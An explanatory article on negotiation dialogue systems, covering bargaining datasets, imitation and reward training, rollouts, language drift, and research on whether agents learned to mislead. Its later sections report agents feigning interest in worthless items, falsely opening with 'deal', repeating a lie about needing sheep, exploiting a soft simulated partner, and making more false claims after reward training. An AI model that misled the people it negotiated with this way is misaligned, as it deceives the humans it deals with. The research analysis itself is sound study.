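# Negotiation dialogue systems: strategy, language generation and misrepresentation

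## What a negotiating agent has to do, and what counts as misrepresentation

A negotiation dialogue system is a program that bargains in ordinary language with a person or another program. Researchers have built such programs to haggle over second-hand goods, divide small sets of objects, trade cards in board games, and act as the other party for people practising negotiation. They usually call the program an agent. It has to choose what to do next, such as which price to offer or whether to accept (strategy), and put that choice into a sentence (generation).

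*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with a seller whose move is to propose $50 and whose sentence is "The bike is brand new. Selling for just $50!" The sentence adds a claim about the bike, which may be untrue. The source of such additions, and whether the program could catch a false one, depend a good deal on how developers design the system. Some train one neural network to produce the reply directly from the conversation, while others separate choosing the move from writing the sentence.

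### Two bargaining tasks

Most of the work uses two tasks. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, introduced the first, DealOrNoDeal, and an agent that learned to negotiate from human dialogues. Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each of them. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some items are worth something to both, so the two cannot both score 10. They chat until one of them marks that they have a deal, and then each separately enters the split they think they agreed on. If the entries conflict, both score 0. They may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score 0.

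The point values are private information, meaning facts relevant to the deal that only one side knows. In the second task, CraigslistBargain, created by He and colleagues, a buyer and a seller haggle over an item from a real advertisement on the classified-ads site Craigslist. Both see the description, photos and listing price, but only the buyer sees a suggested target price, which is the private information in this task. Either side can make a formal offer at any time, which the other accepts or rejects, and either can quit.

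One of their dialogues concerns a ten-year-old television with a new lamp, listed at $275. The buyer's target is $192. The buyer opens at $150, the seller counters with $245 and free delivery if the buyer lives close enough, the buyer asks for $225 with delivery, and the seller agrees. He and colleagues score such a deal by its price alone. Each side gets a utility of 1 at its own target (the seller's target is the listing price) and 0 at the midpoint between the two targets, with a straight line through those points. If L is the listing price, B the buyer's target and p the agreed price, then

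buyer's utility = (L + B − 2p) / (L − B)

and the seller's utility is the same number with the opposite sign. The midpoint for the television is $233.50. At $225 the buyer gets (275 + 192 − 450) / 83, or about 0.2, and the seller about −0.2. So the buyer did a little better than halfway, despite paying $33 more than the target. The free delivery, which a real seller would surely have counted as a cost, does not enter the score at all.

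A party's reservation price, unlike its target, is the worst price at which it still prefers a deal to no deal. Negotiators have good reason to hide it, because a seller who learns that the buyer would pay $260 has little reason to settle for $225. He and colleagues gave the human buyers a target but no reservation price. When they trained agents by reward, they set the payoff for failing to agree at −1, which is also the seller's utility at $192 and the buyer's at $275, so any price between those two is better for both sides than no deal. In DealOrNoDeal, any split that gives a player even one point is better for that player than no deal.

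A buyer and seller haggling over the price of a television are dividing a fixed sum, so every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses. Negotiation researchers call this distributive bargaining. In integrative bargaining, the parties negotiate several issues, and each can give way on those that matter less to it. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems*, class CraigslistBargain as distributive and DealOrNoDeal as integrative.

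Lewis and colleagues print a dialogue that illustrates the difference. The pool held three books, three hats and a ball. For the human player, a book was worth 2 points and a hat or the ball 1; for the agent, a hat was worth 2 and a book or the ball 1. Suppose the human takes two books and a hat, for 5 points, and leaves the agent the rest, for 6. If they then swap the human's hat for the agent's book, both gain a point. The new deal is Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither can do better without the other doing worse. The players in the dialogue did reach this deal, scoring 6 and 7. But to find such a swap, the parties have to reveal something about what they want, which gives each of them an opportunity to mislead the other.

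### The human dialogues

Both datasets came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online jobs for pay. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues, paying $0.15 for each, plus a $0.05 bonus for a maximum score. The players reached agreement in 80.1% of the dialogues, and 76.9% of their deals were Pareto-optimal. They scored 6.0 points on average. The dialogues were short, averaging 6.6 turns of fewer than eight words each.

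He et al. collected 6,682 dialogues from 1,402 postings for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics, setting the buyer's target at 50, 70 or 90% of the listing price. Turns in these dialogues are about twice as long, because people argued for their prices.

The workers argued partly because He and colleagues encouraged them to embellish the item and to negotiate side offers such as free delivery. One worker, playing a seller with only a listing to go by, assured the buyer that the television had no scratches. Another pleaded for a low price, saying the item was for a sick mother. This is unobjectionable as role-play, and nobody lost money, but it is more awkward as training data because a model learns to imitate the conversations with no record of which facts the workers made up. Lewis and colleagues, by contrast, describe the players in their data as generally honest, though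 they give no count.

The two tasks also differ in which claims a researcher can verify. DealOrNoDeal stores each player's values for the items, so a researcher can compare them with what the player claimed to want. CraigslistBargain stores the listing and the buyer's target price, but nothing about the buyer's budget or family, so claims about those can't be checked against the data.

### Agents that chose from a menu

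Earlier negotiating programs mostly worked with symbols. A designer listed the possible moves, and the program picked one. These programs either produced no language or used prewritten sentences.

*Multi-party, Multi-issue, Multi-strategy Negotiation for Multi-modal Virtual Agents* (Traum, Marsella and colleagues, 2008) describes a training exercise in which a trainee playing a US Army captain tries to persuade two animated characters, a doctor and a village elder in Iraq, to move a clinic out of an unsafe marketplace. Each character has seven hand-written strategies, including avoiding the topic, attacking a plan, negotiating over it and advocating it. Fixed rules select a strategy using estimates of how good the plan is, how good it could become if everybody did their part, how far the character controls the topic and how much the character trusts the captain. In one successful run, the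 elder avoids discussing the captain's first plan ("We have many matters to attend to") and then objects to it. When the captain suggests a downtown site, which could be made to work, the elder switches to negotiating and asks for better access to water. The program generates such objections from its own model of what is wrong with the plan. An observer can also tell the strategy from a character's posture, since the doctor crosses both arms when avoiding the topic and puts hands on hips when attacking a plan.

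*NegoChat* (Rosenfeld, Zuckerman and colleagues, 2014) presents an agent that lets people type freely. The agent plays a job candidate and the person plays an employer, and they negotiate salary, hours, pension and a few other terms. A classifier turns the employer's sentences into symbolic acts. For example, if the employer accepts the salary on condition of a ten-hour day, the classifier should produce one acceptance and one offer. It was exactly right on only 56% of the sentences it was meant to handle. An algorithm then takes up the issues in the order people tend to raise them and picks a value to propose. To reply, the program looks up a sentence that someone once wrote to express the same act.

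Rosenfeld and colleagues consider it an advantage that some of these borrowed sentences contain arguments. In one, the agent asks for a salary of 20,000 and adds that working conditions directly affect its effectiveness. The algorithm had worked out the salary, but the reason came with the borrowed sentence. So a program with an entirely explicit strategy was already giving reasons that played no part in that strategy.

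Other researchers used the board game Settlers of Catan, in which players trade resource cards to build roads and settlements. In *Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cuayáhuitl, Keizer and Lemon (2015) built an agent that negotiated in code instead of sentences. It had 73 moves, 70 of which were offers such as S4C, meaning "I will give you sheep for clay". A neural network learned to choose among these moves and won 53% of its games against three rule-based players, whereas a player only as strong as those opponents would win 25%.

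In *Evaluating Persuasion Strategies and Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Negotiation Dialogue agents*, Keizer, Guhe and colleagues (2017) tested several trading strategies against people, who negotiated through a chat window. People won two of eleven games against agents with the learned strategy and five of seventeen against agents with the older hand-written trading rules, which is too few games to rank the strategies. One variant attached hand-written arguments to its offers, for instance that the trade would give the other player the wheat to build a settlement immediately.

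### Five kinds of misrepresentation

Misrepresentation, in the broad sense, means conveying something false about one's preferences, limits or intentions, or about the facts, through a statement, an offer or a promise. At least five kinds matter for negotiating agents, and some don't require a false sentence.

The plainest form of misrepresentation is a false statement of preferences or limits. A buyer who would pay $250 for the television tells the seller that $200 is the most they can pay. Croson, Boles and Murnighan, in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, reserve the word "misrepresentation" for roughly this, presenting a highly desirable outcome as the only acceptable one. It is so common that some writers treat it as an inherent part of bargaining, but anyone who knew the buyer's reservation price would recognise the statement as false.

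A fabricated reason also requires a false statement, as when a seller who never replaced a television's lamp says it has a new one. Knowing the speaker's values and limits does not help to detect this kind of lie, because it concerns the goods or, in other cases, someone's family. Detecting it requires knowing the relevant fact, such as whether the lamp was replaced.

Feigned interest can mislead without a false statement. A player to whom books are worthless demands the books and the hats, then gives up the books as if this were a sacrifice and keeps the hats. "Give me the books and the hats" is a proposal, so it is neither true nor false, but it misleads because listeners infer what people value from what they ask for. Efstathiou and Lemon (2015), in *Learning non-cooperative dialogue policies to beat opponent models*, built that inference into a simulated trading opponent, which revised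 its model of the other side after every trade offer. If the player in the example says "I need the books", the tactic also involves a false statement.

People use a similar tactic. In *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, O'Connor and Carnevale (1997) studied negotiations that included an issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome. In 28% of them, people pretended their interests on that issue were opposed so they could gain on others. Some misstated what they wanted, and others kept quiet about it when the other person made a favourable offer.

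Promises are harder to classify. Suppose the seller of the television offers free delivery at $225 but does not intend to deliver it. The promise is insincere because it conveys an intention the seller does not have, even though it contains no false statement about the television or the price. If the seller meant the promise but later changed their mind, they broke it but misrepresented nothing when making it. The buyer cannot tell which of these happened. Croson and colleagues use "bluffing" for promises and threats that the negotiator will not carry out.

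CraigslistBargain and DealOrNoDeal are poorly suited to studying whether players do what they agreed to do. CraigslistBargain ends with the deal, and in DealOrNoDeal both players get 0 if one goes back on the agreed split. Studying this requires a game in which players act after they have talked.

A negotiator can also mislead by omission, without saying anything false. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, in *Artful Paltering*, contrast a car seller who claims that a faulty transmission works great with one who never mentions the transmission. They add a third practice, paltering, which means misleading with true statements. Efstathiou and Lemon (2014), in *Learning non-cooperative dialogue behaviours*, quote an example from human Catan players. One player asks whether another has rock, and the second player, who does, answers "I've got lots of wheat".

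Efstathiou and Lemon also showed that a program can learn this kind of misrepresentation from reward alone. In their two-player trading game, the agent needed wheat and rock to win, and its opponent needed wheat and sheep. Besides making ordinary trades, the agent could say "I really need wheat", "I really need rock" or "I really need sheep". Its reward depended only on the result of the game. The simulated opponent treated these statements as true, becoming less willing to give up the resource the agent named and more willing to give up the others.

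After training, the agent won 59% of its games. An agent without the three lines, playing an opponent that nobody could manipulate, won 49.5%. The trained agent had used the wheat and rock lines about 156,000 times and the sheep line 18 times, so nearly everything it told the opponent was true. The wheat and rock lines each named one real need and left out the other, and the opponent responded by giving up sheep, which it could not win without.

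In another version, each time the agent used a line, it faced a growing risk that the opponent would notice the manipulation and immediately win. After a shorter training run, the agent used the two true lines a total of 11 times and the lie "I really need sheep" 19,435 times. It lost most of those games. But the lie was useful because it made the opponent keep its sheep and more readily give up wheat and rock, the two resources the agent had to collect.

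## Learning to negotiate word by word from human dialogues

Efstathiou and Lemon's trading agent learned to choose from a short list of prepared lines. Lewis and colleagues instead trained an end-to-end agent, a single model that generates the words of its reply directly from the conversation and its own goals. The training dialogues had no labels for moves such as "proposal" or "rejection", so the agent had to learn both bargaining and English from the conversations between people.

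### From a conversation to a prediction

Each conversation supplied two training examples, one from each player's side. An example starts with the player's goal, g, which is six integers giving the count and point value of each kind of item (books, hats and balls). The dialogue, x, comes next, with markers showing whether this player wrote or read each message. The example ends with the outcome, o, which is six integers giving the number of each kind of item that each player got.

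For example, two players might divide the pool of three books, three hats and a ball so that the first gets all the books and the second gets everything else. If a book is worth 2 points to the first player and a hat or the ball is worth 1, that player's goal is 3, 2, 3, 1, 1, 1 and the outcome is 3, 0, 0, 0, 3, 1. The second player's example has the same words with the markers swapped, a different set of values, and the two halves of the outcome exchanged. Neither example includes the other player's values.

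The model combines four small recurrent networks of a type called a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. A GRU reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of it as a list of numbers. One GRU reads the goal. A second reads the dialogue and, after each word, gives a probability for every word that could come next:

p(x_t | x_0, …, x_{t−1}, g)

Here x_t is the word at position t. To speak, the agent draws a word from these probabilities, feeds it back in and draws another, until it draws the marker that ends its turn. Then it reads the partner's reply and starts again. During training, this GRU predicts the words of both speakers. The agent only needs to predict its own words to talk, but predicting the partner's replies as well lets it simulate the rest of a conversation, an ability Lewis and colleagues later used.

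The remaining two GRUs read the finished dialogue, one forwards and one backwards, and feed a classifier that predicts what the players agreed. The classifier gives probabilities for the possible values of each of the six outcome numbers. It then multiplies the probabilities of the six numbers in each possible division of the items and picks the division with the highest product. Three books, three hats and a ball can be divided in only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 ways, so the program can check them all.

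Training minimises a loss with two parts, summed over all the examples:

L = − Σ_t log p(x_t | x_0, …, x_{t−1}, g) − α Σ_j log p(o_j | x, g)

The first part is large when the model gave a low probability to the words people wrote, and the second is large when it misidentified the deal they reached. Lewis and colleagues set α, the weight on the second part, to 0.5.

This agent's offers exist only as words. It doesn't choose an offer before wording it, and the classifier infers the deal from the transcript afterwards. This design made the data cheap to collect, since nobody had to annotate it, but it also means that a developer who suspects a sentence is misleading has no separate record of the intended move to compare it with.

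### Why imitation gives too much away

An agent trained this way writes fluent English, mostly by reusing messages from its training data. When the model negotiated with a copy of itself, 76% of its messages appeared word for word in that data. But it is a weak negotiator, averaging 4.7 points against people, who averaged 5.8 against it.

Much of this comes from the training loss, which rewards the model for predicting what a person would write next, whether or not that person was bargaining well. The loss also treats all words alike. Writing "one" where a person asked for "two" hats counts as a single wrong word, though the mistake may lose the model several points.

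Lewis and colleagues point to another problem in how the agent chooses between accepting an offer and countering it. There are only a few ways to say yes and many ways to propose something else, so any single acceptance tends to be likelier than any single counter-offer. This would be harmless if the agent sampled replies as often as people wrote them, but Lewis and colleagues sharpened the probabilities to make the output less erratic, which in effect squares each one and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of human replies to some offer begin with "deal" and the other 60% are spread evenly over three other first words. After squaring and rescaling, "deal" has a probability of 57%, so the agent accepts more readily than the people it learned from.

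### Training for points

The first remedy was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Lewis and colleagues made two copies of the imitation model. One copy, the learner, negotiated with the other, which stayed frozen, and at the end of each conversation the learner's reward was its score in the game. Each word x_t that the learner had written then received a share of the credit:

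R(x_t) = γ^(T−t) (r − μ)

Here r is the learner's score, μ is the running average of its scores so far, T is the length of the dialogue and γ is 0.95. Suppose the average is 5.5 and the learner scores 8. The last word gets a credit of 2.5, and a word 20 places earlier gets 2.5 × 0.95^20, or about 0.9. The update changes the model's parameters in the direction

Σ_t R(x_t) ∇ log p(x_t | x_0, …, x_{t−1}, g)

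summing over the learner's own words only. Words with positive credit become more likely in that context and words with negative credit less likely.

The score does not separate the quality of a demand from the grammar of the sentence expressing it. If the learner does badly after writing "can i have the hats", the update makes all of those words less likely, including "the". If it does well after writing a garbled sentence, the garbling becomes more likely. To keep the learner's language close to human language, Lewis and colleagues ran one ordinary imitation update on human dialogues after every four reward updates. This training took 4,086 simulated conversations in total.

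### Looking ahead with rollouts

The second remedy leaves the model's parameters alone and changes how it picks a message. Before speaking, the agent samples 10 candidate messages. For each it simulates five possible continuations of the conversation, called rollouts, writing both sides' words until the end. The value of a candidate u is

R(u) = E[ r(o) × p(o | x) ]

where E stands for the average over the simulated continuations, r(o) is what the agent would score under the deal o that the classifier reads from the transcript, and p(o | x) is the classifier's confidence in that reading. The confidence matters because both players score 0 if they enter different deals. The agent sends the candidate with the highest value.

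In a made-up example, the pool is one book, two hats and three balls. The book is worth 4 points to the agent, each hat 3 and each ball 0. The partner has offered the agent both hats and wants the rest, and the agent is choosing between two candidate replies, "deal" and "i need the book and the hats".

All five continuations of "deal" end at once. The agent gets the hats, worth 6 points, and the classifier assigns this outcome a probability of 0.95, so the value is 6 × 0.95 = 5.7. After the demand, the simulated partner gives in in three of the five continuations, each worth 10 × 0.9 = 9. In the fourth, it holds out until the agent settles for the hats, which gives 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. In the fifth, the dialogue is so muddled that the classifier assigns a probability of only 0.2 to the most likely division, worth 10 points, which gives 2. The average is (9 + 9 + 9 + 5.4 + 2) / 5, or about 6.9,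 which is higher than 5.7, so the agent makes the demand.

This choice is sound only if the simulated partner behaves like real people. If, in five conversations, real people gave in once, held out once and walked away three times, the demand would be worth (9 + 5.4) / 5, or about 2.9, and the agent should have taken the hats. At the end of a rollout, the program considers only divisions that hand out every item, so every simulated conversation ends in a deal, and the method can represent the risk of a breakdown only as low confidence.

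### Results depend on the column

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents on scenarios not used in training, first against the imitation model and then against workers on Mechanical Turk. They told the workers that their partners were human, and few seemed to realize they weren't. In the scores below, the agent's comes first and its partner's second.

| Agent | Score against imitation model | Score against people, all talks | Score against people, agreed deals only | Talks with people that ended in agreement | Agreed deals with people that were Pareto-optimal |
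|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 – 5.5 | 4.7 – 5.8 | 6.2 – 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Self-play | 7.1 – 4.2 | 4.3 – 5.0 | 6.4 – 7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 – 5.1 | 5.2 – 5.4 | 7.1 – 7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| Self-play and rollouts | 8.3 – 4.2 | 4.6 – 4.2 | 8.0 – 7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

Against the imitation model, each remedy helps and the two together help most. Against people, the agent with both remedies averaged 4.6 points, about the same as the imitation model's 4.7. That average includes the 43% of its talks that ended with no agreement and no points. In the talks that ended in a deal, it did best of the agents, scoring 8.0 to its partners' 7.1.

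Scores averaged only over agreed deals overstate how well a stubborn agent performs, because they exclude the conversations in which stubbornness prevented a deal. Lewis and colleagues correctly note that this agent outscored its human partners even across all conversations, by 4.6 to 4.2. It led because the people scored lower than the 5.8 they had averaged against the imitation model. The extra training and planning therefore lowered the human score by 1.6 points without raising the agent's.

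When the agent using both rollouts and self-play reached agreement, 82.4% of its deals were Pareto-optimal, compared with 66.2% for the imitation model. Rollouts alone raised the agent's overall score against people to 5.2, while self-play alone lowered it to 4.3.

Facebook, whose AI lab did the work, announced in June 2017 that the performance of its best agent, the one with both remedies, "matched that of human negotiators". The claim is defensible if it means that the agent did about as well as the people it negotiated with, but it is misleading as a comparison with how well people play the game, because people paired with each other in the original data averaged 6.0 points. Facebook also said that people sometimes walk away while the model keeps negotiating until it succeeds, but in the experiment that persistence often made people leave.

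The method did better in a later test. Yarats and Lewis (2018), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, tuned a similar word-by-word model and tested it against people as a baseline for a new design. Imitation alone scored 5.30, reward training 6.01 and rollouts 6.99, while people playing people scored 6.64. The poor result for self-play in 2017 may therefore be partly due to that particular model. They list no agreement rates alongside these scores, so it is hard to tell whether the new agents had fewer people walk away without a deal or scored more in the deals they reached. People rated the rollout agent's language slightly lower than the imitation model's, at 3.43 out of 5 against 3.56.

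### Repeated demands and false agreement

The transcripts help to explain why people left. The agent with both remedies averaged 7.2 turns against people, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model, and it often reworded the same demand. Yarats and Lewis later counted exact repeats in conversations between programs and found that an agent trained with the 2017 mix of reward and imitation updates repeated a message in 12% of its dialogues.

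The agent also annoyed people by opening a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then proposing something different. In an example from Yarats and Lewis, a partner offers two hats and the agent replies "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats". In the human dialogues, messages that begin with "I agree" usually come near the end, and the partner rarely reopens the bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model learned this pattern and so predicted that an offer was more likely to be accepted if it began with those words. Yarats and Lewis found the behaviour only in agents that used rollouts, which is consistent with this explanation because such a prediction would raise a message's estimated value during a rollout.

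One of the published dialogues with a person contains a mild case. The items were one book, one hat and three balls. The balls were worth nothing to the agent, and it asked for the book and the hat. The person refused and demanded the book, leaving the agent everything else. The agent then repeated its first demand as if it were agreeing: "Ok, I will take the book and one hat." The person checked that they would get all the balls and then accepted. The person scored 6 points and the agent scored 10.

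An opening "deal" of this kind falsely conveys that the speaker accepts the offer on the table. A correlation in the human data and a procedure that favours high predicted scores are enough to produce it, without any plan to deceive. Lewis and colleagues also report agents that feigned interest in worthless items, and describe this as learning to deceive.

### The partner that gives in

Both remedies use the imitation model in place of people, as the frozen partner in training or the simulated partner in rollouts. Because that model compromises too readily, agents learn to insist more than they should with people. When He and colleagues trained their own agents, the simulated partner often agreed after a few turns of insistence, while people got annoyed.

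Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, traced this to the human data, in which about 80% of conversations end in agreement. A model that imitates these conversations learns to agree to almost anything. In one of their examples, the reward-trained agent repeated its demand for the hat and all the balls until the imitation model accepted two books that were worth nothing to it, so the agent scored 8 and its partner 0. An agent trained with such partners has no reason to learn that a partner might leave.

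Chawla and colleagues then tried a partner that gave in less easily. They trained one agent in the standard way, froze it, and trained a new agent against it. A conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure, and both agents got 0 points. The new agent's reward was still only its own score. They tested these and other variants with people, in nearly 100 conversations each.

Conversations with the standard agent ended without a deal 19.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the agent trained against the stubborn partner. The latter's average score was not significantly different (5.9 against 5.6), but its human partners' average rose from 4.7 to 6.2. In one conversation, the person cared only about the single book and the agent mostly about the ball. The agent first asked for both, then gave up the book and settled for the ball and two of the three hats. The person scored 10 and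 the agent 7.

They also tried changing the reward. The "fair" version subtracts three quarters of the gap between the two scores, so that if the agent gets x points and its partner y,

U = x − 0.75 |x − y|

Agents trained on this reward lost only 5 or 6% of their conversations, whichever partner they had practised with. A selfish agent trained against one of these fair agents, another soft partner, did worst, losing 24.4%. This is good evidence that the standard agent learned not to compromise more from its agreeable partner than from self-interest as such.

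Current language models still have this problem. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 models on the same book, hat and ball game. A 9-billion-parameter model trained against a frozen Qwen partner reached agreement with that partner in 89.7% of games, but in only 59.6% with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 56.3% with a copy of itself. When trained against a frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro instead, the model reached agreement with that partner in 86.4% of games, but with a copy of itself in only 46.2%.

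Wang and colleagues attribute these drops to tricks that work only on the training partner. That explanation fits the first model well but the second less well, because the second still reached agreement in 88.4% of games with GLM-5.2, which it had not trained with. A simpler explanation for its trouble with a copy of itself is that two negotiators get stuck when both have learned to hold out. Chawla and colleagues found that two copies of the standard 2017 agent got stuck in this way and kept restating what they wanted.

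### When both sides learn

Letting the partner learn too could keep it from giving in too easily, but when Lewis and colleagues tried this, the two models drifted away from human language. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of drift as a general problem in which agents that first learn from human text and then train only to complete a task slowly lose both the grammar and the meaning of the language.

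Reward training can cause degeneration, a collapse into repetitive or ungrammatical language. One cause is that the same parameters control what the agent proposes and how it phrases the proposal, so an update meant to change the proposal also disturbs the phrasing. Yarats and Lewis give this as the reason reward training damages language, and their remedy was to have the model learn codes for what a message does and apply the reward only to the choice of code. Another cause, which they also observed, is that even with a frozen partner, the agent can score well by finding unintelligible strings of words that were absent from the partner model's training data and that it handles badly. When He et al. retrained the 2017 model without its regular imitation updates, the agent repeated the same sentence over and over.

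The other contributor appears only when both sides learn. A frozen partner still responds as a model of human English, so a learner that strays too far risks being misunderstood. If the partner is learning too, odd wording carries no penalty as long as the two adapt together. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) describes how speakers and listeners that learn at the same time can develop habits that suit that pair but differ from what people do. In its experiments, the approach that worked best with people used the reward only to choose among sentences that a language model had already written. The 2017 agent's rollouts work similarly, which may be why they did less harm than self-play.

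Regular imitation updates limit the damage that reward training does to the model's English. After reward training, the 2017 model's perplexity on human dialogues rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 5.47 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely words each time. Lewis and colleagues point out that some of the increase may reflect tougher bargaining rather than worse English. But pressure towards fluency may not preserve every feature of ordinary English. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports that when two translation programs communicated through English, a language-model constraint alone still left them with word frequencies unlike those of ordinary English. Tying the words to images preserved the frequencies better.

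The language of larger models drifts less visibly during self-play. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) found that a language model trained by self-play in a semi-competitive negotiation game used a smaller vocabulary and wrote shorter, less varied dialogues as training went on. The model still did well with people, so it may not have needed much variety in its language.

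Wang and colleagues succeeded in training both sides by giving each its own reward and updates, sometimes pairing the learners with older versions of their partners, and updating the two sides at different rates. The resulting 9-billion-parameter agents reached agreement with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 93 to 98% of games. Their agreement rate was 97.4% with the partner they had trained alongside but about 71% with a copy of themselves, so some habits specific to the training pair seem to have remained. In another task, a sales agent phones simulated car buyers and tries to get permission to contact them on WeChat. When Wang and colleagues removed both the older partners and the staggered updates at once, the sales agent's messages decayed into repetitive templates after about 25 rounds of training.

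The sales task also gives some evidence on truthfulness. Wang and colleagues had another model check the agent's claims against the customer details it had. A 9-billion-parameter agent that only imitated real sales calls had a hallucination rate of 2.5%. After reward training, the rate was between 8.5% and 13.5%, depending on the training partner. Among smaller models, the rate rose from about 10% to more than 25% in two cases and barely changed in the third. Rewarding an agent for closing the sale does not by itself keep its claims accurate, just as rewarding the 2017 agent for points did not keep its sentences grammatical.

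### The "invented language" of 2017

The drift from English became famous in July 2017, when news sites reported that Facebook had shut down an AI because it had invented its own language. Gizmodo collected some of the headlines, including "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". Most stories quoted an exchange between two agents called Bob and Alice, in which Bob wrote "I can i i everything else" and Alice replied "balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" several more times.

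The exchange was real, but Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that "there was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down". He said that in some early experiments the agents were rewarded only for achieving their goal, not for using good English. After thousands of conversations, they were using words in ways that people would not. The team wanted agents that could talk to people, so it stopped those experiments and changed the training.

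The dates support this account. In its announcement of 14 June, Facebook had already explained that the researchers kept the second model fixed because updating both had led the agents to develop "their own language for negotiating". It also mentioned the training on human-like language that prevented this. The alarming headlines appeared a month later and described as an emergency a problem the team had dealt with before publishing. In the published tests with people, the agents wrote ordinary English.

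It is less clear whether the strange text counts as a language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared it to shorthand, in which saying "the" five times might mean wanting five of an item. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates a similar line as "I'll have three, and you have everything else". Quartz suggested that "iii" might stand for "want" or "orange", although the game had no oranges. Lewis told Snopes only that the agents had a simple language "in some sense". The 2017 paper mentions the divergence in one sentence and does not test whether the number of repeated words matched the number of items an agent wanted. Some of the repetition may have been a code, and some may have been the same degeneration that He and colleagues saw when they trained the model without its imitation updates.

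## Feigned interest in worthless items

Lewis and colleagues wrote that their 2017 agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design", a famous claim that has outlasted the story of the agents' invented language. Their evidence was that the agents feigned interest in worthless items and later conceded them. They called deceit a complex skill that requires forming hypotheses about another's beliefs, and noted that children learn it relatively late. Attributing such a skill to a network that summarises the conversation so far in 128 numbers is a strong claim.

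### How a search for points can select a misleading line

They propose that a model trained to imitate the people in their data gives misleading messages a low probability because those people were generally honest. Rollouts choose among candidate messages by predicted score, so they can still select a misleading message if its score is high.

Sampling ten candidates is enough to make feigned interest noticeably more common. Suppose that in 5% of conversations, the imitation model opens by demanding something it doesn't value. The chance that at least one of ten sampled candidates contains such a demand is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the simulations always rate that demand highest, the agent will feign interest in about 40% of conversations instead of 5%. But every candidate comes from the imitation model, so if that model never made such demands, the search would have none to select. Reward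 training has the same limit because it also starts from what the model already produces.

Neither method requires a model of the partner's beliefs. During a rollout, one network generates both sides' messages, and the only item values it receives are the agent's own. It has learned which replies tend to follow which messages. If people who have just refused a large demand often accept a smaller one, the network can learn that pattern and the search can exploit it, whatever its cause. The network may also have learned some representation of the partner's beliefs, but Lewis and colleagues did not look for one.

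### A conversation about four books

One published example comes from a conversation between a person and the agent that used both self-play and rollouts. They had four books, two hats and a ball to divide. Each hat was worth 5 points to the agent, and the books and the ball were worth nothing. To the person, each book was worth 1 point, each hat 2 and the ball 2.

The agent opened by offering the ball in exchange for everything else. The person refused, complaining that the ball "is not going to give me anything". The agent replied that it needed the hats and the person could have the rest, and the person agreed.

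| Division | Agent's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|
| Opening demand: agent takes books and hats | 10 | 2 |
| Final deal: agent takes hats only | 10 | 6 |
| One hat each, books and ball to the person | 5 | 8 |

Only the person made a false statement about preferences in this conversation. The ball was worth 2 points to them, as much as a hat. They may have misread the screen, meant that 2 points was next to nothing, or lied to get a better offer. The agent's claim to need the hats was true, since all its points came from them. If the agent misled the person, it did so by asking for the books, which were worth nothing to it.

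Demanding the books could not raise the agent's score directly, but it could have made the next proposal look generous, because the person's share rose from 2 points to 6. If the agent had first asked for only the hats, the person might have held out for one of them, leaving the agent with 5 fewer points. But the person might also have accepted at once. The final deal is Pareto-optimal, and its total of 16 points is the highest possible for this pool. Two players who had shown each other their values could easily have agreed on it.

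### A planned concession or a high opening bid

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of feigned interest. They give no rate, do not say which of their agents did it most, and do not compare the agents with people given the same item values. They also have no conversations in which the agent opened honestly in the same situation, so we cannot tell from their example whether the pretence improved the result.

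A greedy opening would look the same as feigned interest. A player who begins by asking for nearly everything will ask for worthless items whenever the pool contains some. When the other side objects, the player gives up those items first because it loses nothing by doing so. Agents that had trained against a partner that gave in too easily had good reason to open with high demands.

The agent's treatment of other worthless items also fits this explanation better than it fits a settled tactic. In the same conversation, the agent's first message gave away the ball, which was also worth nothing to it. In the dialogue where it later repeated its demand as if agreeing, it started by offering the worthless balls.

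A researcher could test this fairly directly by saving the rollouts, the conversations that the agent simulates before each message. If the demand for the books scored well because the simulated agent later dropped the books and the partner then let it have both hats, the program chose the demand for the sake of the later concession, which is a plan in a modest sense. If the demand scored well because simulated partners gave in to it, it was a high bid. The saved rollouts would also show whether the candidate messages included an honest request for the hats and how that request scored.

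For agents without rollouts, a researcher could vary what the partner says. In half the conversations, the partner would mention early on that it wants the books, and in the other half that it has no use for them. An agent that wants the books as a bargaining chip should ask for them more often in the first case, because it gains nothing by giving up something the partner doesn't want. A merely greedy agent has no reason to ask more often in the first case. This difference would not show up in ordinary play, because the rules guarantee that any item worthless to one player has some value to the other.

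A further experiment would be needed to test whether pretending to want the books gets the agent a better deal. The researcher would fix the agent's first message so that it asks for only the hats in half the negotiations and for both the hats and the books in the other half. People would then bargain with the agent as usual.

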